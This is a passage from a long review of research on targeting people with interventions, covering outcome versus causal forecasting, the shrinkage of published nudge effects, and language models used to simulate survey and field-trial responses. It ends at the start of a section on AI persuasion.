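Many companies still choose which customers to contact by forecasting what they will do, not by estimating the effect of contacting them. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, argue that this is often sensible, because a company only needs to know which effects are large enough, not how large each one is.

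Suppose an advertisement is worth showing to a customer if it raises their chance of buying by more than one percentage point, and for a certain customer the true effect is three points. A model that estimates ten points would lead to the right decision, even though it is much further from the truth than a model that estimates half a point, which would lead to the wrong one. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* extends this idea by fitting the model to the profit from contacting each customer, and reports two field experiments in which this approach earned more than competing methods.

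Fernández-Loría and Provost tested outcome forecasts on data from the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. They trained a causal tree on users from both groups to estimate the advertisement's effect. They also trained an ordinary decision tree to forecast purchases and similar actions, using only users who hadn't seen the advertisement. Although the causal tree had more than six times as much training data, the ordinary tree chose whom to target at least as well on held-out users, whatever share of users the advertiser wanted to reach.

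The explanation resembles the one for the student reminders. The characteristics that predicted a purchase also predicted a larger effect, and purchases were easier to forecast than effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost conclude that an outcome forecast can reasonably substitute for an effect estimate when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the company only needs to rank people. They acknowledge that such forecasts have done badly in customer retention, where some effects are negative. The comparison also used a single causal tree, a weaker method than a causal forest.

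Their argument is about how to build a ranking, which still has to be checked with a trial. Criteo had chosen at random who saw the advertisement, and without that they could not have told whether the ordinary tree ranked people in the right order. But checking a ranking takes much less experimental data than training a causal model. An organisation with years of ordinary records and one modest trial may therefore be able to steer people about as well as one with a huge trial.

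Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, present a method for correcting an existing outcome forecast with a small experiment. The most cautious correction keeps everyone in the same order and only rescales the scores to match the size of the effects. It helps a company decide how far down the ranking to go, but it can't fix a wrong ranking. A more flexible correction adjusts the scores of groups for whom they are misleading. The most flexible one uses the score as one more characteristic in a causal model. In simulations and a test on advertising data, the cautious correction did best when experimental data were scarce, and the flexible ones did best when they were plentiful.

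### Recent trials

*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, in which targeting by risk seems to have worked. A model forecast which people with a history of mental health needs would return to jail within a year. The county had no past data on who responds to outreach, so the model could forecast only who would return to jail, not who would respond to outreach.

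The researchers suspected that the people at highest risk might have needs too great for a phone call and a visit to help. So they divided people into three risk levels and randomly chose some at each level for outreach. The staff who contacted them didn't know anyone's risk level.

The largest and most consistent effects were in the highest-risk group. Outreach clearly raised the share who used the county's mental health services, by 10.8 points from 16%. It also seemed to reduce the share arrested by 6 points and time in jail by about 12 days from an average of 44, but chance could explain either drop. The evidence was weaker still for the estimated 3.7-point fall in the share who returned to jail. The pandemic disrupted both the outreach and the courts during the trial.

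One possible reason why the highest-risk people were a good choice here and a bad one in New York is that a constant shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Without outreach, 51% of the highest-risk group in Johnson County returned to jail. The New York students at highest risk of missing the deadline had little chance of meeting it, so the same shift would have had less effect on them. On this account, targeting by risk should work best when even the people at highest risk have a fair chance of avoiding the bad outcome, provided the message pushes everyone in the same direction. The Kansas trial was not designed to test this explanation, and its effects on jail are too uncertain to confirm it.

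How much an organisation knows about each person also matters. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) examines whether a lender should require a fixed repayment schedule of every borrower or only of those for whom a causal forest predicts a benefit. It treats the effects estimated from a long list of borrower characteristics as correct, and counts how many borrowers a rule based on a shorter list would assign wrongly. This measures what the lender loses by knowing less, but it doesn't reveal errors in the estimates from the long list.

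The comparisons by Athey and colleagues, Ascarza, and Fernández-Loría and Provost each reuse data from a trial that randomly assigned who got the message. A more direct test would apply one targeting rule to half of a population and the other rule to the other half, then compare how much each half changed. This test would have to be very large. In the student aid study, the gap between 68% and 75% of the benefit amounts to about half a percentage point in the share of students who file. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that gap would need more than 300,000 students, or fewer if it included only students on whom the two rules disagree.

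## Nudge trials and the shrinking of published effects

Targeting helps only if there is a message that works, and for almost twenty years governments have looked to psychology for such messages. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented but not the options or their prices. Examples include reminders, simpler forms, and letters telling people that most of their neighbours have already paid. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), and within a decade more than 200 government teams were applying it. Because nudges can't rely on money or compulsion, nudge trials test whether knowing how people think is enough to change what they do.

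A nudge that did well in a published study may do nothing for an agency that copies it. The published effect may never have existed, or it may have been real only for the people and circumstances in the study. It's also possible that some version of the nudge would work for the agency, but nobody can say in advance which one. A better model of people could help an agency judge whether an effect will carry over and which version to use. It can't make a nudge work if the published effect never existed, and a model built on studies that report such effects will itself be wrong.

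### Two government teams and the academic journals

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with the records of two of the largest nudge teams in the United States. The teams' 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. Most of their nudges were letters or emails, such as a postcard from a city encouraging people to repair their homes. The teams' nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in the academic papers.

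According to the working-paper version, *RCTs to Scale* (2020), the median nudge in the journals went to 484 people, compared with 10,006 for the government teams. A typical journal trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points, while a typical government trial had the same chance of detecting one of 0.8 percentage points.

Small trials exaggerate effects if researchers publish only statistically significant results, meaning results that chance alone would rarely produce. Suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points. In a typical journal trial, the estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant. Only about one trial in eleven would produce an estimate that high, by luck, and those estimates would average about 5.5 points, four times the true effect. In a typical government trial, the threshold is about 0.6 points, so almost every trial would reach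 it and the average estimate would be about right.

The academic papers showed signs of this selection. Their best result fell just above the significance threshold more than four times as often as just below it, while the government trials showed no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since the academic studies more often involved talking to people face to face.

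Plain errors also inflated the academic average of 8.7 points. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on their blog Data Colada, checked the largest effects behind that average. The top three came from a Swedish supermarket. In one case, organic bananas rose from 25% to 76% of bananas sold after an employee told shoppers that they cost no more than others. The researchers had compared these shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales, not with those of a randomly chosen group. Another large effect, 27 points, came from comparing school cafeterias that had both nudges and a professional chef with cafeterias that had neither. Most of that difference existed before the experiment.

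DellaVigna and Linos then rechecked the larger half of the effects and dropped the faulty studies. The academic average fell to 6.4 points, still more than four times the government teams' figure.

Even the figure of 1.4 points may be slightly too high. The teams' records include every trial, but a team can still choose which outcomes and analyses to emphasise. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found that the trials' results fit better with a model in which some negative findings go unreported. They call this evidence only suggestive. They also compared 32 of the federal team's analysis plans with its final reports. In 30 cases, the report gave the main outcome as planned or disclosed the change, but 28 of the plans did not specify a sample size.

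DellaVigna and Linos, however, regard 1.4 percentage points as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do. Their figure averages all the nudges tested, but an agency that tests several can adopt the most effective one. They also excluded the one trial that changed a default, the option people get if they do nothing.

### The dispute over the average nudge

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues published a much broader analysis in *PNAS*, combining more than 440 effects from over 200 papers. To compare outcomes as different as calories eaten and money saved, they used Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. The average effect was 0.43, equivalent to about six and a half points on an IQ test. They calculated that the average could be as low as 0.08 if publication bias was severe, but based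 their conclusions on 0.43.

The same journal published two letters of objection. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the average by combining two kinds of model. One kind estimates how much more likely journals are to publish some results than others. The other estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, based on whether less precise studies report larger effects. The analysis gives more weight to models that fit the data better.

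In the table, "information" covers nudges such as labels; "structure" covers changes to how options are arranged, including defaults; and "assistance" covers help such as reminders. The last column shows how many times more likely the data are if the average effect is zero than if it isn't.

| Nudges | Average *d* before correction | Average *d* after correction | Support for a zero average |
|---|---|---|---|
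| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 34 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9 |

For all nudges together, the data are about equally likely whether or not the average effect is zero. So the letter's title means that the evidence for an average effect disappeared, not that anyone had shown the average to be zero. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero.

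This is closer to the government trials than it sounds. Without a nudge, 17.2% of people in those trials did what the agency wanted. An increase of 1.4 points is a *d* of about 0.04, which is too small for most academic studies to detect but easy to detect in trials with 23 million people.

The other letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), focused more on how much effects vary than on their average. Szaszi and colleagues applied three corrections of their own and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they point out that if the average is 0.08, 95% of effects in the studies would still be spread over a range of about 1.00 on either side of it. An agency choosing a particular nudge learns almost nothing from such an average. It needs to know when a nudge works, and Szaszi and colleagues say researchers have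 barely begun to identify those conditions. According to Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, Mertens and colleagues did not dispute any of their critics' substantive objections.

Data Colada goes further, calling both the original average and the corrected ones meaningless because they combine results that have nothing in common. The studies behind the 8.7 points have the same problem. The environmental ones include the organic banana study, an attempt to get households to put "no junk mail" stickers on their letterboxes, and a conference that asked economists to pay to offset the carbon from their flights.

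Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the corrections. Of the effects that Mertens and colleagues collected, 91% were positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Because most of the published effects are small and positive, fitting this curve puts its centre near zero, which implies that many studies with negative results went unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly.

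This is a good reason not to conclude that nudges never work. Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model, but that is less useful to an agency, because the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average. An agency gets that average only if it knows beforehand which nudges will work and can avoid the negative half.

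It is also unsafe to guess the direction of every distortion. P-hacking is the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) estimates that the average published effect in the nudge data would have been 0.96 under selective publication alone, compared with 0.53 with p-hacking as well. One possible reason is that p-hacking gets modest estimates published, which lowers the average by offsetting estimates that are large by chance.

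Larger reviews also find that effects shrink. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses covering over 9 million people. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction, though it stayed clearly above zero. The interventions included financial incentives and training in decision-making as well as nudges. The blog post *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a review of nudges alone, which combined 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants. Its corrected average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The review found no reliable way to identify the settings where nudges work, and rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality. The post doesn't name the review, so these findings deserve less weight than those of Kaiser and colleagues.

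### Real effects that do not carry over

Selective publication doesn't explain every disappointment. The student aid reminders had nearly twice the effect in their second year, and both trials were large. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied why a nudge's effect varies, using 123 trials with over 20 million people and two large trials of COVID-19 vaccination messages.

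One reason is that people differ in how motivated they already are. A reminder helps someone who wants a vaccine but keeps forgetting to book it, and does little for someone who doesn't want it. The vaccination messages had smaller effects on people who had not had a recent flu shot and on people in counties that voted Republican in 2020. A nudge tested on willing patients may therefore have less effect when an agency uses it on reluctant ones.

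Results also depend on what the researchers count. In the first vaccination trial, patients of UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider, received text reminders. The same reminders had three different effects:

| Vaccinations counted | Effect of the reminders (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within four weeks | 2.8 |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 1.0 |
| Anywhere in California, within eight weeks | 0.05 |

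The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the extra patients vaccinated at UCLA Health would apparently have been vaccinated elsewhere in the same month, and nearly all the others within another month. The reminders did change people's behavior, and earlier vaccination can matter in a pandemic. But an agency that wanted to raise the number of vaccinated people would have gained almost nothing, even though the first measurement was correct.

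Saccardo and colleagues find the same pattern across the 123 trials. Studies that counted outcomes more narrowly tended to report larger effects. Those trials differ in many other ways, so the vaccination data are stronger evidence. Differences in motivation and measurement also help explain why academic trials report larger effects than government ones, even after allowing for publication bias. Part of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos found may therefore reflect real effects on different people and outcomes.

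### Whether experts can pick the winner

If effects vary as much as these analyses suggest, an agency could gain a lot from knowing which nudge to use. Researchers have tested whether experts know this by asking them to forecast the results before seeing them.

Experts tend to overestimate the effects of nudges. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the average effect in the government trials, and the median answer was 4 points. Those who worked on nudges for a living gave a median of 1.95, much closer to the actual 1.4. They may have done better because they see failures as well as successes, whereas others rely on published papers. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that, in an exercise study, behavioral scientists expected the average nudge to add 2.5 gym visits a week. It added about one visit every six weeks, a fifteenth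 as much. In another set of trials, the behavioral scientists forecast an average effect of 4.98 points, and the result was 1.61. Even the scientists who had run the most trials overestimated the effects.

Choosing the best nudge requires effect accuracy, which means getting the differences between nudges right. Someone who expects too much of every nudge can still choose the best one. But overestimating nudges may lead an agency to send a letter when a subsidy would work better, or to run a trial too small to detect the real effect.

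A *megastudy* tests many interventions at once on people from the same population. *Megastudies* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two led by the behavioural scientist Katherine Milkman. In the first, 30 scientists working in small teams designed 54 programmes to encourage exercise and tested them on 61,293 people. The most successful programme, a bonus for returning to the gym after a missed workout, increased exercise by 27% compared with a control group and by 16% compared with a basic programme of planning, reminders and tiny payments. In the second, 689,693 pharmacy patients received one of 22 sets of text messages about flu shots, or none. The most effective set told patients on more than one day that a flu shot was waiting for them.

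Neither experts nor lay people predicted the winner in either study. This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it may seem, because someone can rank interventions fairly well and still miss the best of 54. The winner probably also benefited from luck, which nobody can predict. Still, the researchers learned from the megastudy what they had not predicted from their own expertise, at a cost of $2.6 million for the gym study.

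*Politicizing mask-wearing* (Dimant, Clemente and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest contrast between forecasting how people behave and forecasting how an intervention will change their behaviour. The researchers asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and lay people about an experiment with seven messages promoting masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The forecasters predicted how Republicans and Democrats would respond without a message, on four measures such as intending to wear a mask or signing a pledge, and how much each message would change those responses. The correlation between their average forecasts and the results was 0.82 for behaviour without a message and −0.03 for the messages' effects.

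The forecasters had high outcome accuracy and no visible effect accuracy. But the experiment found no evidence that any of the messages worked, so the measured effects probably differed mostly by chance. Even a forecaster with a perfect model of people would have had a correlation near zero. The forecasters' clear mistake was expecting the messages to work. The correlation of 0.82 also rests on only eight numbers, and anyone who had followed American politics could have guessed that Democrats would be keener on masks.

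A rough calculation suggests how much an agency might gain from better forecasts of effects. Suppose it chooses among ten interventions whose effects average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.13, as in the corrected results of Kaiser and colleagues. Choosing at random gives an expected effect of 0.06. With an effect accuracy of 0.5, the selection formula gives 0.16. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because part of that variation comes from differences between populations and behaviours, which the agency can't choose.

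Sunstein (2026), in *Nudging and Its Discontents*, expects governments to get much better at nudging over the next decades with AI's help. AI systems could help by forecasting effects more accurately than the experts did, or by making testing cheaper.

### Small effects on many people

A small effect can still be worthwhile if a message reaches enough people, and rewording a letter that an agency already sends costs almost nothing. Harford (2026), in *Nudge or tax?*, reports on a review of more than 600 studies by the economists John List, Matthias Rodemeier, Sutanuka Roy and Gregory Sun. Electricity bills that compare households with their neighbours might cut consumption by 4% to 7%. To get a 4% cut from prices alone, a government would have to raise them by 11%. Matching the best nudges for cigarettes would take a 28% price rise.

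List and colleagues also find that a reminder raises flu vaccination more than making the vaccine free. The UCLA Health results are a reason to check whether such reminders produce more vaccinations or only earlier ones. A cost-effective nudge may still have little total effect. List and colleagues estimate that the best energy tax would produce roughly seven times the total benefit of the best energy nudge. Sunstein responds to critics who raise this point by saying that nobody thinks governments should only nudge.

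He also maintains that some nudges have huge effects. Defaults are the most likely candidates, and Szaszi and colleagues name them as an exception to their warning. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58, but from only 14 observations, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. A default can also have a small effect. Among the economists flying to the conference, 39% paid the carbon fee when they had to opt in and 44% when they had to opt out.

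When defaults work, they require very little knowledge of the people they affect. Sunstein's example is automatic enrolment in free school lunches. A school that enrols every eligible child doesn't have to predict which parents would have forgotten to apply or which reminder would have persuaded them.

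## Language models as forecasters of human responses

Behavioural scientists overestimated the effects of nudges and failed to predict which treatments would work best in the megastudies. A language model might forecast better, because its training text includes more reports of experiments than any scientist could read. Researchers usually get a forecast by simulating a survey. They describe a person to the model and ask how that person would answer a question. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a *silicon sample*, a set of made-up respondents. If half of them also get a message, the difference between the two halves' average answers is a forecast of the message's effect. A silicon sample can predict people's answers well but still be poor at predicting how much a message changes them.

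### A model trained on ten million choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to predict human choices in general. They trained an existing language model further on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. The resulting model can forecast choices in any experiment that can be described in words. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did.

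Critics of Centaur mostly object to calling it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, because the model specifies no mechanism and would probably fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system could give the same answers as people without thinking as they do, so matching answers don't show that it thinks like a person.

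For steering, whether Centaur's forecasts hold when someone tries a new intervention matters more than whether it thinks like a person. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) point out that models of this kind have predicted accurately for new people in familiar tasks and for new versions of familiar studies. Those results fall short of showing that the models can forecast how a new intervention will affect a new population. They also note that much smaller models trained on the same data achieve much of the same accuracy.

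Centaur's data and the data Dezfouli and colleagues used to train their adversary both come from experiments. Training an adversary against Centaur would show whether a general model of choice can replace one fitted to a single task.

### Simulating particular people

Other researchers simulate specific individuals. Joon Park's team interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the interviews. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people did when they answered again two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right.

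*Twin-2K-500* (2025) got a similar result from questionnaires. Its "digital twins" of over 2,000 people, built from their answers to more than 500 questions, were 72% accurate on 17 tasks. That was 88% as accurate as the people themselves were at repeating their own answers.

Most of the accuracy in these figures doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of each person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins with all the personal data scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The full data did raise the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own, so the twins captured some of the differences between people. But the correlation remained modest, and the twins differed from one another less than people do.

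A model can have a low average error even if its predictions don't distinguish one person from another. If most people score close to 3 on a five-point personality scale, a model that always predicts 3 will seldom be far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that when models estimated personality from people's writing, many of the estimates stayed close to what is typical of people, though GPT-4 did better on some traits. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are based on.

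These twins are mostly a general model with a thin personal model on top. They also forecast answers, which are outcomes, and a twin could predict all of a person's opinions without predicting what would change them. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, where they predict how effective each person will find a message, though a person can rate a message as effective and still not act on it.

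### Forecasting survey experiments

The best evidence that language models can forecast experimental effects comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond in each condition. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, which matched or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters.

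The model might have memorised published results, so the team separately checked studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation remained high. It was also high for open-weight models. Memorising published results would not always help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) includes an experiment on whether people are more willing to harm someone described in dehumanising terms. The published effect disappeared when the researchers ran the experiment on their own participants, so a model that reproduced the original finding would have been wrong.

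The forecasts were systematically too large, by about a factor of two according to the economist Steve Bickley, who commented on the version of the study published in *Nature*. Like the forecasts of experts who overestimate every nudge, they may still be useful for choosing between messages, but an agency would have to halve them when deciding whether a message is worth its cost. Bickley also reports that averaging them with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

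In an older study, *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions and gender. The forecasts' correlation with the actual results was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for the averaged forecasts of 119 experts. An improvement like this is expected if scale makes models better forecasters, but the two models differ in more than size and this was a single study.

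Models seem to be worse at forecasting how an effect varies than at forecasting the main effect itself. *The AI interviewer* describes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 replaced the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on something else, such as who the participant is or what else they have read. Matching messages to people requires forecasting interactions.

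Group discussion further complicates forecasting because people also respond to one another. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign policy experiments, first alone and then in groups that discussed the problem. The simulated and human effects went in the same direction in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine, and the human results were public before GPT-4o existed, so they may have been in its training data.

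### How a correlation of 0.95 can pick the worst message

A correlation across many different experiments can be high even if a model can't rank similar messages. Suppose there are three experiments, each with three messages, and a model forecasts the effects in percentage points.

| Experiment | True effects of the three messages | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a policy by its losses | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |
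| Naming the party behind the policy | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 |
| Adding a statistic | −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, −1 |

Across all nine messages, the correlation between forecast and true effects is 0.95. The correlation is high because the model correctly predicts that describing losses moves people more than adding a statistic does, and this difference accounts for nearly all the variation in the table. But within each experiment, the forecasts rank the messages in exactly the reverse order, so a campaign that used them to choose a message would always pick the least effective one.

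More generally, let B be the share of the variation that lies between experiments, and suppose that it is the same for the forecasts and the true effects. Then

overall correlation = B × (correlation between experiments) + (1 − B) × (correlation within experiments)

If B is 0.85, a model that forecasts each experiment's average perfectly but ranks the messages within it at random will have an overall correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 probably did better than chance within experiments. But a campaign choosing among ten versions of an advertisement needs to know the correlation within experiments, which is the ρ in the selection formula.

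Megastudies come closer to this situation because they test many interventions with the same goal on the same population. The *Nature* version of the study included 15 megastudies, with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Chance differences in the measured effects may explain some of the drop, as they probably did in the forecasts about mask messages.

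### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Researchers can train a model to simulate people better. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their best model's forecasts matched the distribution of human answers in unseen studies 36% more closely. This is a gain in outcome accuracy, which does not necessarily improve effect accuracy.

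Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured statistical realism and the accuracy of estimated treatment effects on the same simulated people. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and actions (the number of trees they planted through a task). All three outcomes ran from 0 to 100. Li and Ji compared the models with two simple regressions.

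| | Average error for a person's answer | Average error for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3–26.1 points | 8.7–9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 points | 4.3–4.4 points |

The language models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were about twice as large. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to human answers to the same questions. Some of the error in the last column is unavoidable. Each country had only about 80 people per group, so even a perfect forecast would miss the measured effects by a few points.

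Li and Ji then tried different instructions for the models and kept those that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message, as an organisation would if it had no trial results yet. The selected instructions gave the model the answers of six similar people. They improved the fit to individual answers in all three models, but increased the error in predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. For tree planting, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another set of instructions, which asked the model to reason from a person's values to their behaviour, reduced the error in predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons. An organisation that judged the instructions only by how realistic the answers were could easily have rejected this set.

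The forecasts were wrong partly because the simulated people acted on their beliefs much more than real people do. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in the answers from GPT-4o-mini. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite, the forecast effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the forecast effects on action changed in no consistent direction. A campaign relying on such a model could choose a message that changes people's attitudes and wrongly expect it to change their behavior too. The models were small and already dated, so stronger ones may do better.

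### Field trials

Models have had mixed results forecasting field trials, which usually measure behaviour instead of answers. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in forecasting 276 field experiments from economics. The forecasts were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, a forecaster who always predicted that a nudge would help would have been right about the direction of 91% of the nudge effects that Mertens and colleagues collected.

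Batistoni and colleagues examined two trials in much more detail. Both tested ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and the other in rural villages in Ghana, and both used official records to determine who got vaccinated. The researchers set aside 60% of each trial for testing. In these test groups, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points in Sweden, and a small cash payment raised it by 13.3 points in Ghana.

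The researchers first tried models that had no data from the trials, and some missed the vaccination rate by as much as 75 points. Training on related experiments and surveys removed the largest errors, but four models trained this way predicted that the Swedish payment would have effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, without extra training, predicted 4.2. That matches the trial's estimate, which was published before GPT-4o's training, so the model may have remembered it. Models don't always recall results in their training data, though. OLMo 2's public training data include the Swedish trial, but the model did not reproduce its results.

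Batistoni and colleagues then trained models on a *pilot*, a fifth of each trial. Most of the forecast vaccination rates were now within sampling error of the true ones, but the forecasts of the interventions' effects were less accurate. In the Swedish pilot, the payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points, and the models trained on the pilot alone forecast 1.6 to 2.8 because they had learned the pilot's result, including the part due to chance. The next table compares the typical error of these models' forecasts across all the interventions in each trial, in percentage points, with the errors of two forecasts that need no language model.

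| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| The pilot's own effects | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any intervention | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Chance alone could produce errors of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana, so these trials can't show which forecast was best. They do show that a model can reproduce vaccination rates very well without any sign that it can predict the interventions' effects.

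The Swedish models could also predict to some extent which individuals would get vaccinated. They reduced the squared error of the forecasts by 15–17% compared with giving everyone in a group the same probability. A regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did equally well. Yet the Swedish models underestimated the payment's effect by two to three percentage points. If a model ignores an effect of five percentage points, its probabilities are off by 0.05, which adds only about 0.002 to the average squared error. By comparison, answering "50%" for every person gives an average squared error of 0.25. Training a model to predict individuals therefore does little to correct its estimate of the effect, and its score for individuals would hardly reveal the mistake.

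### Letting simulated people choose the message

A direct test of whether predicting people helps to steer them would use simulated people to choose a message, then randomly assign real people to get either that message or an alternative. Few such tests appear to exist. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) comes fairly close, because it gave the same appeals for greener behaviour to real people, to simulations built from real people's profiles, and to wholly invented people. All three groups moved in the same direction, but on one measure the simulations moved 7.5 points further than the real people, and the invented people moved 11.1 points further. The persuasion strategy made almost no difference to another measure, how remote climate change felt, so a simulation could have done little to help choose a strategy for changing it.

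If a finished trial randomly assigned people to ten messages, researchers can also check which message the simulated people would have picked and look up how it did. The *Nature* study used its archives to assess this way of choosing interventions. Bickley explains that it also tested a harmful use by checking whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID-19. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone find the most damaging existing ones.

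A replay covers only messages that somebody thought worth testing. A company could instead have a language model write thousands of messages and keep the one that simulated people respond to most. As with the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, this search may exploit mistakes in the model of people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats simulated responses as a surrogate, a convenient measure used in place of the one of interest. In general, a surrogate is safe only if it captures every way the message affects the real outcome. Li and Ji suspect that simulated people miss whatever participants draw from their own experience, because it isn't in the text.

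The missing experiment would start with, say, ten new messages that have the same goal, all written after the model's training ended. Before anyone sees a result, each of these methods would choose one message:

- simulated people alone
- experienced staff alone
- staff who can consult the simulated people
- a general rule, such as using the type of message that did best in the last trial
- a random draw

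The researchers would then randomly assign real people to receive one of the ten messages or none, and record what they do over the following weeks. Since every method chooses from the same ten messages, one trial can score every method. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the simulated people's forecasts have an effect accuracy of 0.4. The selection formula then gives a gain of 0.6 points over the random draw. If the staff's accuracy is 0.3, the simulated people's advantage over the staff is only 0.15 points.

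Such tests would be expensive, partly because these differences are so small. If half of the people would do the desired thing anyway, a trial needs over 100,000 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 percentage points between two messages. A single contest would also prove little, because with an accuracy of 0.4, the message that the simulated people pick will be worse than average about a quarter of the time. The researchers would have to repeat the contest on many topics.

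Another group could test personal models. Each person in it would get the message with the largest forecast effect on their own digital twin, while everyone in a comparison group would get the message with the largest average forecast effect. If the twins contain little information beyond demographics, the messages should work about equally well in both groups, unless demographics alone are enough to predict which message works best on whom.

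## Persuasion experiments with language models

Researchers have been comparing personalised messages with general ones for about a decade, first in advertising and more recently with language models. In the clearest experiments, one group receives messages from a system that has information about them, and another receives messages from the same system without that information. If knowing the person is what makes AI persuasive, the first group should be persuaded much more than the second.

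### Targeted advertisements

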